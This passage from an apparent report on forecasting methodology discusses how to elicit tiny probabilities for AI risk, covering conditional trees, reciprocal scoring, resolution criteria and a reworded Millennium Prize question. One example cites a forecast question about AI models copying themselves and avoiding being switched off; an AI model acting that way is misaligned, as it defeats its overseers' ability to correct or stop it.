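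Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris, suggested splitting the extinction question by the share of people who survive, and guessed that this would make estimates much lower. The XPT superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction, so someone who held both views would think that about 18% of such catastrophes end in extinction. Suppose that person instead estimated the chance that such a catastrophe leaves at most 10% of humanity alive, then the chance that at most 1% survive if that happens, and so on through six thresholds, down to about 8,000 people. If they answered 50% each time, their estimate for the last threshold would be 0.03%, less than a tenth of 0.38%. To stay at 0.38%, they would have to answer about 75% on average.

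The lower figure could be a correction, because people who say "extinction" may be thinking of a disaster that leaves millions alive. It could also come from a habit of answering 50% to hard questions. To find out, researchers could ask some people about two thresholds and others about six. If the final estimate keeps falling as the number of thresholds rises, the steps themselves are probably lowering it.

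### Conditional trees

A conditional tree keeps the branches that a chain leaves out. For each intermediate event, the forecaster gives the chance of the final outcome both if the event happens and if it doesn't. With event A and outcome E,

P(E) = P(A) × P(E if A) + P(not A) × P(E if not A)

The AI sceptics in Karger's project, for example, put a 1% chance on an evaluator finding by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being switched off. They said this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower it to about 0.09% if the evaluator finds no such thing, because 1% × 1% + 99% × 0.09% is about 0.1%. Researchers can check this if they ask forecasters for estimates under both outcomes. The two estimates also show that the sceptics expected to learn very little from the question.

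Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock hope that such trees will slow people's "descent" into tiny probabilities and make their reasoning visible, but they do not report testing whether the resulting numbers are more accurate. Trees also quickly become too large to estimate by hand, since ten yes-or-no events produce 1,024 combinations.

Language models could fill in trees of that size cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year before it was written, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. Researchers expect gradual improvement, and the institute is working on a new test.

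A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. If governments are most likely to restrict AI after a frightening accident, a catastrophe could be more likely when there are restrictions than when there are none, even if the restrictions help. Alexander describes how the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well forecasters distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play it again many times. They can't do that with AI policy, but adding earlier events to the tree, such as whether an accident has happened, makes the comparison fairer.

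### Reciprocal scoring

Even with the ideal format, people need a reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve in their lifetimes. The XPT's organizers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of short-range forecasts. For long-range questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another skilled group's forecasts. They also asked for each person's own belief but didn't reward it.

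Keeping the two answers separate lets a person who thinks everyone else is wrong state an honest belief and still earn the reward. If respondents gave only the prediction, that disagreement would be missing from the data.

The evidence that reciprocal scoring rewards accuracy comes mainly from short-range questions. Near zero, the incentive also depends on how the scoring measures closeness to the group's answer. If someone predicts 0.1% and the group's answer is 0.4%, the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, but the odds differ by a factor of about four. Scoring in log odds therefore gives people more reason to think about small numbers than scoring in percentage points.

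*Improving judgments of existential risk* estimates how much reciprocal scoring could achieve. In its example, biological threats have a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and a policy chosen by one trusted expert would lower this to 8%. Using reciprocal scoring in four ways, including to select better policies, would lower it to 5.7%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call these effect sizes "guesswork", and the example is a plan for research, not evidence that the method works.

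### Resolution criteria and wording

Unclear resolution criteria distort forecasts most when the probability is near zero. If an AI milestone has a 0.1% chance of happening and there is a 1% chance that an administrator will wrongly resolve the question as Yes, the correct forecast is about 1.1%, most of which comes from the chance of administrator error. The same 1% chance of error would hardly change the forecast for a milestone with a 40% chance of happening.

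Clear resolution criteria are hard to write in large numbers. One automated system generated 14,073 forecasting questions with full resolution criteria, but only 1,793 (13%) passed all of its checks on quality, ambiguity, difficulty and whether anyone could resolve the question.

LEAP's question about scenarios for AI progress had clear criteria, but it asked panelists to predict a share of votes, while readers wanted to know the chance of rapid progress. Take again the panelist who gives rapid progress a 2% chance and expects 70% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Three similar questions have different correct answers:

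| Question | Correct answer for this panelist |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 2% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the score depends on the squared error? | 4.3% |
| What share will choose it, if the score depends on the absolute error? | 3% |

LEAP used squared error, so the best answer was 4.3%. Few people would work this out during a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. The institute corrected its report, but it can't fix the answers of people who thought they were giving a probability.

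The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid but can still count how many panelists chose each scenario. A better version would ask for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The answer would be a real probability that can be scored, and for the panelist above it is about 2%. A critic of the question also suggested asking separately for each person's own probability, even though nobody can score it. If the two answers are far apart, the panelist probably distrusts the panel or has misread one of the questions.

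### Separate answers for "never", "not by this date" and "cannot be judged"

A single probability box can't show what a person means by 0. LEAP's Wave 8 question about AGI separated some of the meanings by asking whether the event would happen before 2100 and then, if so, when. A general version could have three parts:

- How likely is it that this will ever happen? A respondent may choose "never", which the form defines as a chance below 1 in 10,000.
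- If it does happen, how likely is it to happen by the date in question?
- If you can't judge, is that because the question is unclear or because you don't know enough about the subject?

A question can ask separately for the chance that an event ever happens and the chance that, if it does, it happens by the deadline. Someone who answers 60% and 2% has an overall forecast of 1.2%. Another person might reach about the same figure by giving the event a 1.2% chance of ever happening and being almost certain that it would happen by the deadline if it did. News of fast progress should affect these two people's forecasts very differently, but they would give the same answer to a question that asked only for the overall probability.

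Without a numerical definition, "never" can mean anything from "impossible" to "not in my career". Defining it with a number also gives analysts a range for the answer, so they don't have to invent a replacement for 0. However, few people can judge whether something has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever happening, so the first part may produce numbers no better than the ones it replaces.

The third part, a "can't judge" answer, removes zeros that aren't forecasts. If 40 of 100 respondents enter 0, and 20 of them do so only because they have no idea, the share of forecasts that are zero is 20 out of 80, or 25%. But busy people may use "can't judge" to skip difficult questions, and those who do give a forecast may have stronger views than those who don't. A survey should therefore report how many people chose this answer and why. If many say the question is unclear, it needs rewriting.

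### Rewriting a question about the Millennium Prize Problems

Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In its short form, the question might be "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026?" A forecaster could have answered 5% because AI seemed too weak, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years before it accepts a solution, or because a person would probably help. These steps separate the reasons:

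1. Define the problem. "A Millennium Prize Problem" becomes any of the six that were open on 1 July 2026, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's official descriptions state them. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof of any of the four official versions counts, including the two that experts might regard as a loophole.
2. Choose a test that can finish in time. "Solve" becomes the public release of a complete proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement matches the famous problem. Three named mathematicians therefore have to approve the formal statements before forecasting begins.
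3. Define AI's part. "AI" becomes an AI system that found the main argument, according to the published account of the people who release the proof. A second question adds that nobody gave the system mathematical guidance after its first instructions.
4. Add later dates. Forecasters answer for the end of 2026, 2027 and 2030, and say whether they expect it ever to happen. They can also say that they are unable to judge.
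5. Help with small numbers. Forecasters choose an order of magnitude and then a number, which the form displays both as a percentage and as "1 in X". The form shows the chance of rolling a six (17%) and of getting ten heads in a row (0.1%). It also mentions that mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, or about 4% a year.
6. Check the answers. The probability can't fall as the deadline moves later, and it can't be higher for an AI system working without guidance than for one that had help.

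The main question then reads:

> How likely is it that, by 31 December 2026, someone will publicly release a Lean-verified proof of one of the approved statements and credit an AI system with finding the main argument?

Alpöge's proof would probably resolve this question as Yes if the mathematicians had approved a suitable statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It would not resolve the second question as Yes, because he guided Claude at the start. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could meet that stricter condition, but only if Lean accepted a complete version by the deadline.

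These criteria would have been harder to write in July, when few people would have guessed that the test should involve millions of lines of Lean. But even an imperfect version would have made the 5% more informative. A forecaster who chose 5% because of the two-year wait would have had to give a higher number, while one who thought AI was too weak could have kept it.
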